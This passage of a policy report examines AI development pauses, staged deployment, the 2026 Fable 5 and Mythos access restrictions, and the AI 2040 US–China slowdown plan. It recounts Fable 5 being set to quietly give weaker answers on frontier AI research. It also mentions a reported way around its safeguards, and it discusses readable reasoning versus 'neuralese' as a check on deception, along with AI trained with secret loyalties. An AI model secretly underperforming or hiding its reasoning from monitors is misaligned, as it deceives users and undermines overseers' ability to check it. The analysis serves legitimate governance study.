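Scher and colleagues reply more directly that a halt of decades would be worth it. They think that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that no known method would make superintelligence safe. Somebody who shares that view would see an indefinite pause as a drawback to manage. Somebody mainly worried about concentrated power has less reason to accept it, because whoever enforced the pause would hold exceptional powers for as long as it lasted.

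Barnett's predictions that a ban would last and that countries would break it are also in some tension. If countries can get enormously rich by breaking a ban, they also have a strong reason to lift it, and companies have a strong reason to lobby them to do so. Both predictions can be right only if some countries keep the ban while others cheat. That may well happen, and it would be worse for accountability than if every country kept the ban or the ban were lifted.

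### An exit condition about power

Most of these exit conditions are about safety or regulation, and Buterin's is a date. A system can pass every safety test and still serve one owner, and somebody planning to seize power would want a reliably obedient system. Legal definitions can also miss this risk. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This less clearly covers a weaker system that an elected president uses to stay in office.

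A statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025 comes closest to setting a political condition for restarting development. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it will be safe. Public approval is valuable, but a popular leader can win it for a plan that leaves nobody able to object later.

A restart condition about power would have to test whether outsiders could still stop the most powerful developer, or the government, afterward. The literature on pauses has little on how to do this. The simplest part of one possible design is to measure the gap between the strongest system anywhere, released or not, and the strongest system that an independent rival controls. Limiting that gap to 2 to 1 would mean a lead of less than one doubling, or 3.6 months at the pace METR estimates. Developers would have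 to let outside testers examine their internal models, since the public ones might be far behind.

A government could also measure response time by running drills, much as banking regulators run stress tests to see whether a bank would survive a crisis. In one drill, a regulator would order a developer to suspend a model, the developer would appeal, a court would rule, and inspectors would confirm that the model is off. If this takes nine months and the window at full speed is six months, the institutions aren't ready for full speed. By the formula used earlier, they could cope if progress ran at less than two-thirds of that pace.

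The drill's result could therefore set a speed limit for the restart, with a higher limit for faster institutions. This avoids part of Barnett's problem, because nobody has to prove that a system will never do harm. But participants would know it was a drill and would have agreed to take part, so it would not show whether a president would obey a court order with real power at stake. The restart condition would also need rules that are hard to ignore, such as one that no single person commands most of the military's AI. Inspectors would have to confirm that the armed forces had set up their systems that way.

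Someone then has to certify the results. The developers shouldn't do this alone, and neither should the agency that enforces the pause, since it may lose powers when the pause ends. A legislature could require separate approval from a court, an audit office and a committee on which the opposition has a veto. But each of these bodies could then delay the restart to extract favors, and companies with strong existing models might pay them to do so. If the pause ended automatically whenever the certifiers disagreed, the companies most eager to restart would have a reason to cause a disagreement. A very low speed limit is probably a better default than a full halt or a full restart, because neither side could get everything it wants by blocking the decision.

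## Releasing AI in stages, and who gets access first

Staged deployment gives testers and regulators time to examine a powerful model before millions of people depend on it. But during that time, which can last months, the developer and others with early access can use a model that everyone else lacks.

### From staff to the public

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the stage reveals | Who usually decides on the next one |
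|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff and their AI agents | What the model can do, and how it fails in the company's own work | The developer |
| Selected partners | Chosen companies, agencies and testers | How it performs on systems the developer doesn't own | The developer, sometimes after talking to a government |
| Paying customers | Anyone who pays and accepts the terms | How people misuse it, and which failures appear only at scale | The developer |
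| General release | Everyone, including free users | How it affects schools, jobs and politics | The developer, if it later considers publishing the model's parameters |

Companies often merge the last two stages. A company can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Later stages can reveal problems that earlier ones miss. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, two governments and several outside organizations spent thousands of hours before launch trying to break the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model. Within three days of the launch, the US government had received a report of a way around the safeguards.

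The developer sees most of this information first and usually decides how much of it to share.

### The case for gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, gives a formal argument for adopting a new technology slowly. In their model, the new technology improves faster than the old one, and each sector of the economy chooses when to switch. The new technology might cause a disaster, after which some sectors would be unable to switch back. Society doesn't know at first whether the danger is real, but it grows more confident that the technology is safe the longer no disaster occurs.

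A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and a dangerous one has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each year. The chance of a disaster in the first year is then 10 percent. A sector gains 10 units by switching now rather than a year later, but if a disaster strikes, the sector has a 50 percent chance of being stuck with the damage. If the damage is 40 units, the expected loss is 2, which is less than the gain, so the sector should switch at once. If the damage is 400 units, the expected loss is 20, and the sector should wait until the yearly chance of a disaster falls below 5 percent, which takes about five years without a disaster.

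Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should start slowly and then speed up, with the riskiest sectors adopting last. If the damage from a disaster grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement can be a reason for slower adoption. Waiting gives up only the gains from that period, while a disaster could cause losses that last and grow with the technology. Without regulation, companies adopt too quickly because they don't bear all of the damage, and a rule that treats every sector the same generally can't fully correct this.

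Utah is trying something similar on a very small scale. In October 2026 it began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews its decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

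This scheme loosens oversight based on evidence rather than on a set date. If the first 100 cases contain no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below about 3 percent, and after 500 clean cases it is probably below 0.6 percent (both at 95 percent confidence). But a harm that affects one patient in 10,000 has only a 5 percent chance of appearing in 500 cases. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but a regulator who copied the scheme for a model that can break into banks would need other evidence about rare disasters.

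Getting an acne-prescribing system early gives nobody power over anyone else, and Acemoglu and Lensman's model also leaves out the possibility that one group uses the technology against those still waiting for it. Their result is about when to use a technology, not when to sell it. If AI research counts as a sector, it should be among the last to adopt AI, because the potential damage there is large and hard to reverse, but AI companies' staged deployment puts it first.

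### Who had Claude Mythos, and when

Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Claude Mythos on February 24, 2026, according to the essay *Beware delaying public deployment*. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues find in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the model was available internally for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it.

The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. In early April, Anthropic gave it to about 50 organizations so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page on the program, lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

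Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On June 2 the company invited about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries to join if they met its security requirements. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

Choosing partners this way is sensible if the aim is to protect the most people quickly, but it also favors organizations that are already large. A small bank that competes with JPMorganChase had to wait, and none of the named launch partners was a court, a legislature or a newspaper. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations would need such tools, so the first 200 were at most one in a thousand of them. But Google and Microsoft are rivals that could use what they learned to restrain Anthropic.

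Anthropic wrote on June 2 that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as its first publicly available model of this class. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, which may explain why the release came so soon. But it had published no standard for outsiders to judge whether the wait was too long or too short.

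Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to trusted partners. Fable has extra safeguards that block requests for help with hacking, so the public got most of the model's abilities 15 weeks after staff first used a version of Mythos. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a 15-week lead amounts to a factor of about 1.9. The public still can't use the model's hacking abilities, and in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the newer Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners.

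### The block on Claude Fable

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of export controls of its kind.

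The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's security team had flagged the problem to the White House. Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in finding the problem minor, but the government offered little public evidence to the contrary.

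Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use the newest models | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 to early April | Anthropic's staff | Anthropic |
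| Early April to June 9 | Staff and about 50 partners, with about 150 more invited on June 2 | Anthropic |
| June 9 to 12 | The public (Fable 5) and trusted partners (Mythos 5) | Anthropic |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers, though the order did not bar American staff | US government |
| June 26 to 30 | A set of American organizations (Mythos 5) | US government |
| From July 1 | The public (Fable 5) and approved partners (Mythos 5) | Anthropic and the US government |

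The public had Fable for three days, then lost access for the next 19. *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that the order may have slowed use inside Anthropic but did not stop the company from developing new models. The order could make sense as a way to keep a dangerous tool from foreign attackers, but it was counterproductive as a check on Anthropic's power, because customers lost the model while the company's American staff could keep using it.

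The government also decided who regained access first. Choosing the order gives officials another way to favor friendly companies, particularly if they keep their reasons secret. Anthropic said it wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The practice has since spread without a statute. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes an informal arrangement in which companies "voluntarily" hold models back until they can satisfy the government about safeguards against hacking. Such an arrangement is much harder for a company to challenge than a written order, which it can take to court.

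Anthropic has promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to its most advanced models, along with staff to help test them. This lets people outside the company examine a model before its release, but it also gives the executive branch access sooner than the legislature and courts that are supposed to restrain it.

### Limiting the gap between internal and public models

The AI Futures Project recommends limiting how far a company's internal models may be ahead of the ones it sells, among other near-term policies in its AI 2040 plan, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique that supports this limit but objects to much of the plan. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo extends the concern to governments, since a secret state project could be as far ahead of the public as a company could.

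*Beware delaying public deployment* suggests a stricter rule for models that can do most or all AI research. The company would have to release such a model to the public before using it for its own research. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, went further in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), proposing that the company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could.

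Howard was reacting to a restriction that worked the other way. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a paragraph of Fable 5's 319-page safety document that the model would quietly give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. After complaints, Anthropic replaced the hidden restriction with a filter like those it used for other sensitive subjects, according to *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Customers now knew about the restriction, but they still couldn't get the help with AI research that Anthropic's own staff presumably could. A restriction like this may slow rivals, but it preserves the developer's advantage in using AI for AI research, which would matter most in an intelligence explosion.

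A regulator would therefore have to give the same tasks to the strongest version that staff use and to the version an ordinary customer can buy, with all its safeguards on. It would need separate results for AI research, hacking and other abilities that confer power. Checking only whether a company had released its latest model wouldn't be enough. By that measure, the gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be zero, although only one of them will help with serious hacking.

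How much each party can use a model matters too. Mythos Preview cost partners $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent it and $125 per million it wrote. A company that owns its chips can run far more copies than most customers can afford. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes disclosures about usage as well as capabilities, safety measures and governance, which would help a regulator notice this gap.

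Existing law is a weak basis for such a limit. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds that American and European rules focus on models that outsiders use, and that their ambiguous scope could leave internal systems uncovered. California's SB 53 does require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. At today's pace, capability grows about 1.8-fold between reports. The law also requires a developer to publish a more detailed report before releasing a new frontier model, which adds work to a release that would narrow the gap between internal and public models.

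### How a gap limit slows development

Suppose a company needs S months of testing and safeguard work between the first internal use of a model and its release. The public is then S months behind, so by the earlier formula for leads the internal model is ahead by a factor of 2^(S/D). To keep this factor at or below a legal limit r, the doubling time D has to be at least S/log₂(r). With a limit of 2 to 1, capability can't double faster than the company can get a model ready for release. (This calculation is original and treats capability as a single number.)

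| Time from internal use to release | Slowdown needed at today's 3.6-month doubling time | Slowdown needed at a 1-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | None |
| 3 months | None | 3-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 6-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 12-fold |

Anthropic's 15 weeks would barely have complied with the limit, and only if Fable 5 counted as a full release. During an intelligence explosion, the same limit would force a large slowdown without anyone having to predict the explosion or decide when it had begun, whereas a compute cap needs constant updating to have that effect.

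The weakness is that a company can also comply by testing less, so a regulator would have to set minimum tests. The company would then have a good reason to invest in faster testing. Some of that investment would be welcome, but a company in a hurry might also pressure its testers.

Releasing models sooner also helps other developers, who can use them for research or train their own models on the outputs. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, because it speeds up the field and shrinks the leader's lead. If the rule slows the leader by a third but lets five followers catch up within months, the balance of power improves, but lawmakers may not gain any time to write laws.

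### When a capability is too dangerous to release

A strict gap limit gives a company an awkward choice if its model could help somebody make a biological weapon. The company could comply by releasing that ability, which would be reckless, or by taking it away from its own staff as well.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with limited access to its knowledge of biology. It launched the model with a very broad filter that blocked many harmless questions, then refined it. Anthropic says that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that blocking questions this way suits biology better than hacking, because it does less harm to people working on defense in biology.

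Taking hacking ability away from everyone would have delayed the Glasswing partners in finding those 10,000 flaws. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and a head start for defenders is valuable if rivals are that close.

A gap limit could make an exception for one dangerous ability at a time, so that the public still got the rest of the model. Inside the company, only a small group with a defensive task would have access to that ability, and an outside auditor would log how they used it. The exception should expire, because otherwise a company could keep its most profitable advantage to itself indefinitely by calling it dangerous.

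*Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively concludes that delays probably reduce misuse in the near term, have an unclear effect over roughly one to five years, and are likely to be harmful in the long run. It assumes that models like Mythos pose little risk of a global catastrophe. Someone who thinks the next model could help kill millions of people should accept a wide gap in access for a while, even if that somewhat weakens the balance of power.

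### When waiting gives checks time

Releasing a model in stages gives slow-acting checks time to work if the company has to wait too. Suppose the public waits six months for a model. If the company's staff keep moving to better models during that time, at today's pace they end up 3.2 times ahead of the public. If the company instead develops and uses nothing beyond the level under review, outsiders get six months to prepare for a system that isn't changing, and the staff's lead doesn't grow.

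People outside the company also have to learn about a model early. A legislature can use the whole waiting period if it learns of the model when staff start using it, but gains nothing if it learns at launch. Anthropic's announcement in April gave banks, software makers and governments about nine weeks' notice before Fable 5. The White House used the time to prepare an executive order on AI and security, which the president signed on June 2. Nine weeks would make little difference to a legislature that needs 48 months to respond.

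Early access does more for accountability if it goes to people who can contradict the developer, such as rivals, independent testers and the staff of legislative committees. Even then, *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that access for selected partners probably misses most of the benefits of a public release, because many more people learn what the models can do when everyone can use them. Published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal would make favoritism harder to hide if a government decides who gets access sooner.

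Staged release assumes that companies will eventually release their models. A company whose model can do the work of its best researchers might earn more by keeping the model to itself than by selling it, and could limit it to internal use indefinitely. A law that requires tests before release would then never apply to that model, and the public might not know the model existed.

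## A US–China slowdown designed to spread power: the AI 2040 proposal

*AI 2040*, a plan the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, would require AI developers to publish their research as they go, so that no company could keep its strongest model secret. The requirement would apply in the United States, China and eventually every other country with a significant AI program. It is the most detailed plan so far for slowing AI down and spreading power at the same time.

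The plan is written as a story, with more than a dozen supplements. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. In the story, AI is the main issue in the American election of 2028, and the new president begins a deal with China in 2029. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

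AI 2040 recommends this course, but its authors don't expect it to happen. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that they put the chance of something like it at between 5 and 20 percent. Even if governments carried out the plan, he sees a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi points out that people who think superintelligence is far off should oppose the plan, because it imposes heavy burdens to slow development that they already expect to be slow.

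### Four principles

Kokotajlo reduces the plan to four principles:

- Buy time. Governments forbid intelligence explosions, so AI improves at roughly the pace of recent decades.
- Publish research. Developers make public what happens in the data centers where they train frontier models.
- Diffuse AI. Several companies in several countries reach the frontier.
- Keep progress reversible. If the deal fails, the parties destroy the data centers they have built since it began.

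In the story, AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while governments install monitoring equipment. It then resumes under a cap on capability that the US and China raise together, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In the mid-2030s, AI matches the best human experts in almost every profession, and governments hold it at that level for several years.

Companies can still make more copies of permitted models during that halt, so the economy keeps growing extremely fast. The halt continues, and no one takes the last step to superintelligence, until researchers think they can make such a system pursue the goals people intend.

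The plan doesn't set up a world regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, while the others watch and object if something alarms them.

### How slowing and publishing would spread power

Kokotajlo expects the first two principles to bring about the third, though neither would be enough alone. Slowing everyone equally preserves the leader's relative lead. A ceiling makes the leader wait while others catch up, and published research lets them use the leader's methods. A company that was six months behind in 2030 would have years to close the gap. By the late 2030s in the story, many companies sell AI as a commodity.

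Companies with equal models can still have very unequal power. If one has ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many copies. The plan changes this distribution too, according to figures in Forethought's critique of it:

| Share of AI compute | Before the deal | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Rest of the world | 12% | 45% |

America's compute advantage over China falls from 10:1 to less than 2:1. (Whether that is desirable depends on how much one fears the Chinese government.) But the table only shows each country's share, and a country's chips may belong to very few people. A company that owned three-fifths of America's share in 2040 would have more compute than all of China.

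The publication rule applies to research and leaves customers' conversations private. Data centers that serve customers would work much as they do now, while training centers would post public logs of their activity. Outsiders could see a model's architecture, its training methods and the values its developer was trying to give it. The model's parameters would stay secret, so that terrorists couldn't strip out its safeguards.

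This is the plan's main protection against secret loyalties. Kokotajlo compares it to the ingredient list on food, which lets a buyer check whether a "healthy" product is healthy. His example is a recent experiment in which Anthropic's Claude was more likely to recommend a job when the employer was Anthropic. If the training records were public, other researchers could judge whether Anthropic had added that bias deliberately.

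Publication also restrains governments. If only officials could inspect a company's models, the president could secretly order the company to make the models loyal to the president. Private auditors could be corrupt or miss something, and if they came once a month, a company could break the rules between visits. With public logs, rivals would constantly look for each other's violations.

Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He disagrees, although he thinks full publication may be the part of the plan least likely to happen. His fallback is several independent auditors who can check a company's answers against the underlying data.

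Publication could also weaken the slowdown. A company has less reason to invest in a discovery it must give away, but researchers like to publish, and companies that let them may attract better researchers. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement reports that Dean found this point compelling and accepted that most of the slowing of algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. Another commenter worries that people could use published methods to improve open-weight models they have already downloaded. The ceiling would do little to restrict those models, though their owners would still need a lot of compute to make rapid progress.

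### Sharing the income

Economic output in the story grows about 85 percent in 2032–33. This worries governments, which cap the number of chips and robots to limit growth to about one doubling a year. Companies trade permits for the chips and robots, and governments pay the proceeds to citizens.

This citizens' dividend starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write parts of the scenario. The amounts are adjusted for a drastic fall in prices, but a 64-fold rise in two years is still hard to take seriously as a forecast. thezvi also finds the economic projections too optimistic, but thinks the plan would still work with much weaker growth.

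Kokotajlo sees the dividend partly as a measure against concentrated power, because it gives the public money that would otherwise go to a few companies. But it replaces workers' income better than their leverage. People who live on a dividend have no labor or income tax to withhold, and a government that wanted to punish them could stop their payments. The dividend would be safer if a constitution guaranteed it or a fund outside the government's control paid it.

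The plan relies on AI to help citizens protect themselves in other ways. Honest AI advisers would help voters see through propaganda and notice when they were losing power. The US and China could also agree not to train AI to be extremely persuasive.

Reliable lie detectors, which arrive in the mid-2030s, could help the public check its leaders or help leaders escape those checks. In the main story, voters make politicians answer questions while connected to one. Kokotajlo accepts that leaders might instead use them to find and purge potential whistleblowers. He would still rather let many independent companies develop the detectors than ban them, because a secret military project might ignore the ban and leave only the leader with a working device.

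### Why the plan lasts only about a decade

A slowdown longer than ten years might help courts and legislatures more, but AI 2040 argues against it mainly because the deal might not last. Astral Codex Ten compares the deal to arms control. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

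Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that AI 2040's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same in every decade, the agreement would have a 27 percent chance of surviving 20 years intact and a 14 percent chance of surviving 30. A deal that had lasted ten years might be sturdier than a new one, so the 20- and 30-year figures are probably too low.

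Hidden chips are another reason. AI 2040 estimates that the two governments could trace about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, since most are in huge data centers and suppliers keep sales records. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan argues that a secret project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. By the rule that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, the secret project would need about 11 years to go through an explosion that a leading laboratory could have gone through in one. This roughly matches the estimate in AI 2040 that such a project would take more than a decade.

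The plan would mostly leave home computers alone. But if production of consumer chips seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might require permits for those chips too, or a redesign that made them unsuitable for training AI, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

Kokotajlo would extend the ten-year slowdown if society was in turmoil or researchers had made little progress on safety, and shorten it if the next government was about to abandon it anyway.

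### Mutually assured compute destruction

The fourth principle is meant to address overhang, since chip factories keep running throughout the slowdown. If the deal failed, each side could disable the other's new data centers. AI 2040 calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

There are two versions, and Kokotajlo would use both. In one, each country's chips stop working unless the other country keeps sending them a code. In the other, each country builds its new data centers abroad, where its rival could seize or destroy them without attacking its home territory. The scenario puts the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. A strike on a data center in Mongolia seems less likely to start a world war than a strike on one outside Washington. Each country would keep in storage, out of the other's reach, about as much compute as it had before the deal.

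Under the proposal, a country that destroyed its rival's data centers would expect to lose its own. AI 2040 makes the loss this large deliberately, so that neither country would attack over a tariff. Suppose a Chinese company develops a method that lets AI learn quickly on the job but makes existing safety techniques unreliable. If China's regulator allowed it, the United States could protest, impose tariffs or boycott the next Olympics. It would destroy China's data centers only if it feared the new method more than losing its own.

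Hosting the data centers would give smaller countries some power. Mongolia, which has almost no AI industry, could ask for part ownership or access to the logs. But the politics could be difficult. Kyle Corbitt, quoted by thezvi, can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers in their country if the reason is that Canada is a soft target.

Friedman argues that this vulnerability could also make a crisis more dangerous. Some nuclear weapons can survive a first strike, so a country under threat can wait before responding. These data centers could not survive one, which might tempt a government to act on a false alarm before its rival did.

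The deterrent also protects governments better than it protects their citizens. China might destroy American data centers to stop an American superintelligence, but it has no obvious reason to give up its own if an American president uses permitted AI to stay in office.

### How fast a collapse would be

Tom Davidson's main objection, in his essay for Forethought, is that the plan could make an eventual intelligence explosion much faster. He compares the new chips to dry tinder that a city piles up while trying to keep a fire outside its gates.

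Compute in the scenario grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total. It grows roughly 100-fold again by 2040, making it about 10,000 times larger than in 2030. Under the ten-to-five rule, a 100-fold increase makes an intelligence explosion 5 × 5 = 25 times faster, and a 10,000-fold increase makes it about 600 times faster. The last column of the table uses a much weaker rule for comparison.

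| When the deal collapses | Compute relative to 2030 | Length of a one-year explosion, by the ten-to-five rule | Length if tenfold compute only doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100 | About two weeks | 3 months |
| 2040 | 10,000 | About 14 hours | About three weeks |

The 14-hour figure stretches the rule far beyond what researchers have tested, but the objection doesn't depend on it. Even under the weaker rule, if the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be four times faster than if the countries had never made one. Kokotajlo accepts the basic point and says an explosion that would have taken a year in 2029 might take a month in 2033.

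Such a collapse could quickly undo the dispersal of power. Kokotajlo thinks even a six-month lead matters little as long as nobody starts an intelligence explosion. But if an explosion took two weeks, a company with a two-week lead could finish before its rival began. A legislature would have about a week to respond in 2033, compared with six months before the deal.

The plan would also make more companies able to start an explosion, since it aims to let more of them reach the frontier. Companies would publish methods that regulators then judged too dangerous to use, so a country that left the deal could adopt them all at once. Davidson thinks this would make the slowdown unstable, because a government that expected someone else to break the deal would be tempted to break it first.

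How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI is without the plan. If the present race is 99 percent likely to end in extinction, a faster intelligence explosion later can't make things much worse. But if the risk is 10 percent because a chip shortage would have prevented an explosion, the plan would remove that shortage, and the outcome if the deal collapsed could be much worse than with no deal.

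Starting the cap on chips earlier would reduce the danger. In the scenario, compute growth doesn't slow to at most one doubling a year until about 2034. If that limit applied from 2030, compute would be 8 times larger by 2033, and an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about 12 weeks. (This is the report's own calculation, using the ten-to-five rule.) By 2040 it would still take only about three days, so an earlier cap mainly protects the first few years.

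### Whether anyone would destroy the data centers

The deterrent is meant to prevent such an explosion, but Davidson doubts it would work, partly because inspectors might have too little time. If an explosion takes two weeks, they have to detect it within days, and an investigation that is quick by diplomatic standards could finish too late.

Destroying the data centers might also take too long. The arrangement becomes more complicated as more countries reach the frontier. For example, if the United States could reach only some of Europe's data centers and China could reach only the others, neither could stop Europe without the other. The United States would have to trust China to act, even though China might have joined Europe's project.

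Davidson worries most that governments would choose not to punish violations. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching nuclear attacks, but under the AI plan it might also deter them from responding to a violation. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race.

The violator's chip factories and the robots that build new ones would have to be destroyed along with its data centers, because the violator could soon use them to replace the data centers. By then, these factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia, the chip designer, has already persuaded the US government to loosen export controls on its chips. The pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

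Kokotajlo agrees that the other countries might not act. In his example, a new American president believes researchers have solved the safety problems and lets companies start an intelligence explosion. Other governments are worried, but not enough to destroy their own economies, so the Americans go ahead. He thinks this would still be better than the present race, because everyone would have had several years to study the risks. He adds that other countries would act if they expected the United States to conquer them.

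That answer works better for open threats than for ambiguous ones. A government planning to dominate others would have good reason to sound cautious and promise to share the benefits, and its rivals might have only a few days to decide whether to believe it.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction automatically if they detect a violation, which would make the threat more believable. But the systems could then wreck much of the world's economy without any elected official's approval, and whoever programmed them would decide what counted as a violation. These are serious drawbacks for a plan that aims to keep power in many hands.

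### Growing hardware or improving software

Davidson proposes that governments instead stop the construction of data centers and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal then collapsed, companies could start building again, but that would take a long time, and they would have no large stock of chips ready to drive an intelligence explosion.

AI 2040 gives several reasons for preferring hardware to better algorithms. Better algorithms are hard to take back, because nobody can make the world's researchers forget them. New AI designs are also more likely than extra chips to break existing safety techniques.

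Many current models write out their reasoning in text, which lets people look for signs of deception. A future model might instead reason in strings of numbers that no human can read, which researchers call "neuralese". If readable reasoning needed ten times as much compute, developers with plenty of chips could still use it, but a fixed chip supply would put them under pressure to switch to neuralese.

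Davidson considers this a serious drawback of his proposal. But he thinks people will eventually have to learn to make unreadable systems safe anyway, and could start with help from weaker, readable ones. He also argues for starting with software because changing course would be easier. A government can permit construction later, but it would struggle to get rid of thousands of data centers it had already allowed. This is persuasive about chips, but nobody could reverse software progress either if that turned out to be the mistake.

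Software is also easier to steal, so improvements would probably reach secret projects. Davidson suggests favoring methods that work only at large scale, which would be of little use to a project with few chips.

Governments may be better at controlling physical things than algorithms. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training method. American regulators, already busy with other complaints, take months to realize that the method matters, and by then several competitors have copied it. The commenter doubts that rules on algorithms could slow progress more than twofold, and would rather dismantle the chip supply chain, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. One reply was that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if nobody else were making progress.

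Kokotajlo calls Davidson's proposal very reasonable and says he would be happy with it. Someone who worked on the scenario for months prefers a similar version with heavy restrictions on compute, and thinks it could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

Neither Davidson nor Kokotajlo says much about how the choice would affect who holds the chips. If construction stopped at the start of the deal, the United States would keep about 80 percent of the world's AI compute, and countries outside the US and China would have only 12 percent. Publishing software would give everyone similar models, but American companies could run far more copies. The original plan spreads chips much more widely but makes a collapse far more dangerous. Governments could combine some of the advantages by fixing the total number of chips and moving some of them to other countries, though the United States would have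 little reason to agree.

### Whether governments would keep the agreement

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as fundamentally an arms control deal. Each country could take its time over safety without worrying that the other was cutting corners. Inspections would ease that worry, but they wouldn't make either government want the deal.

Friedman's main criticism is that inspections can detect violations but can't give a country a reason to keep accepting the rules after its leaders change or its rival gains ground. Two governments can fear the same disaster and still disagree about who should lead, who sets the ceiling and who may inspect military sites. Friedman expects Washington to reject the deal because it would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. If the deal instead protected a decisive American lead, Beijing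 would see it as containment.

Friedman also thinks the plan gives each country the other's strengths. China becomes as open to independent audits as the United States, and the American president commands private companies with a speed more typical of China. In reality, Congress controls spending, courts hear objections and the Senate votes on formal treaties. A president who could impose the plan as quickly as the story requires would already have escaped some of the slow-acting checks the plan is meant to preserve.

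Kokotajlo replies that political limits can shift suddenly in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union became close wartime partners soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. More recently, the Trump administration went from opposing AI licensing to blocking a Claude model. But both examples show governments acting fast in an emergency, whereas the plan needs them to keep a promise for ten years despite the sacrifices it requires. An American president can serve at most two four-year terms, so at least one successor would have to agree.

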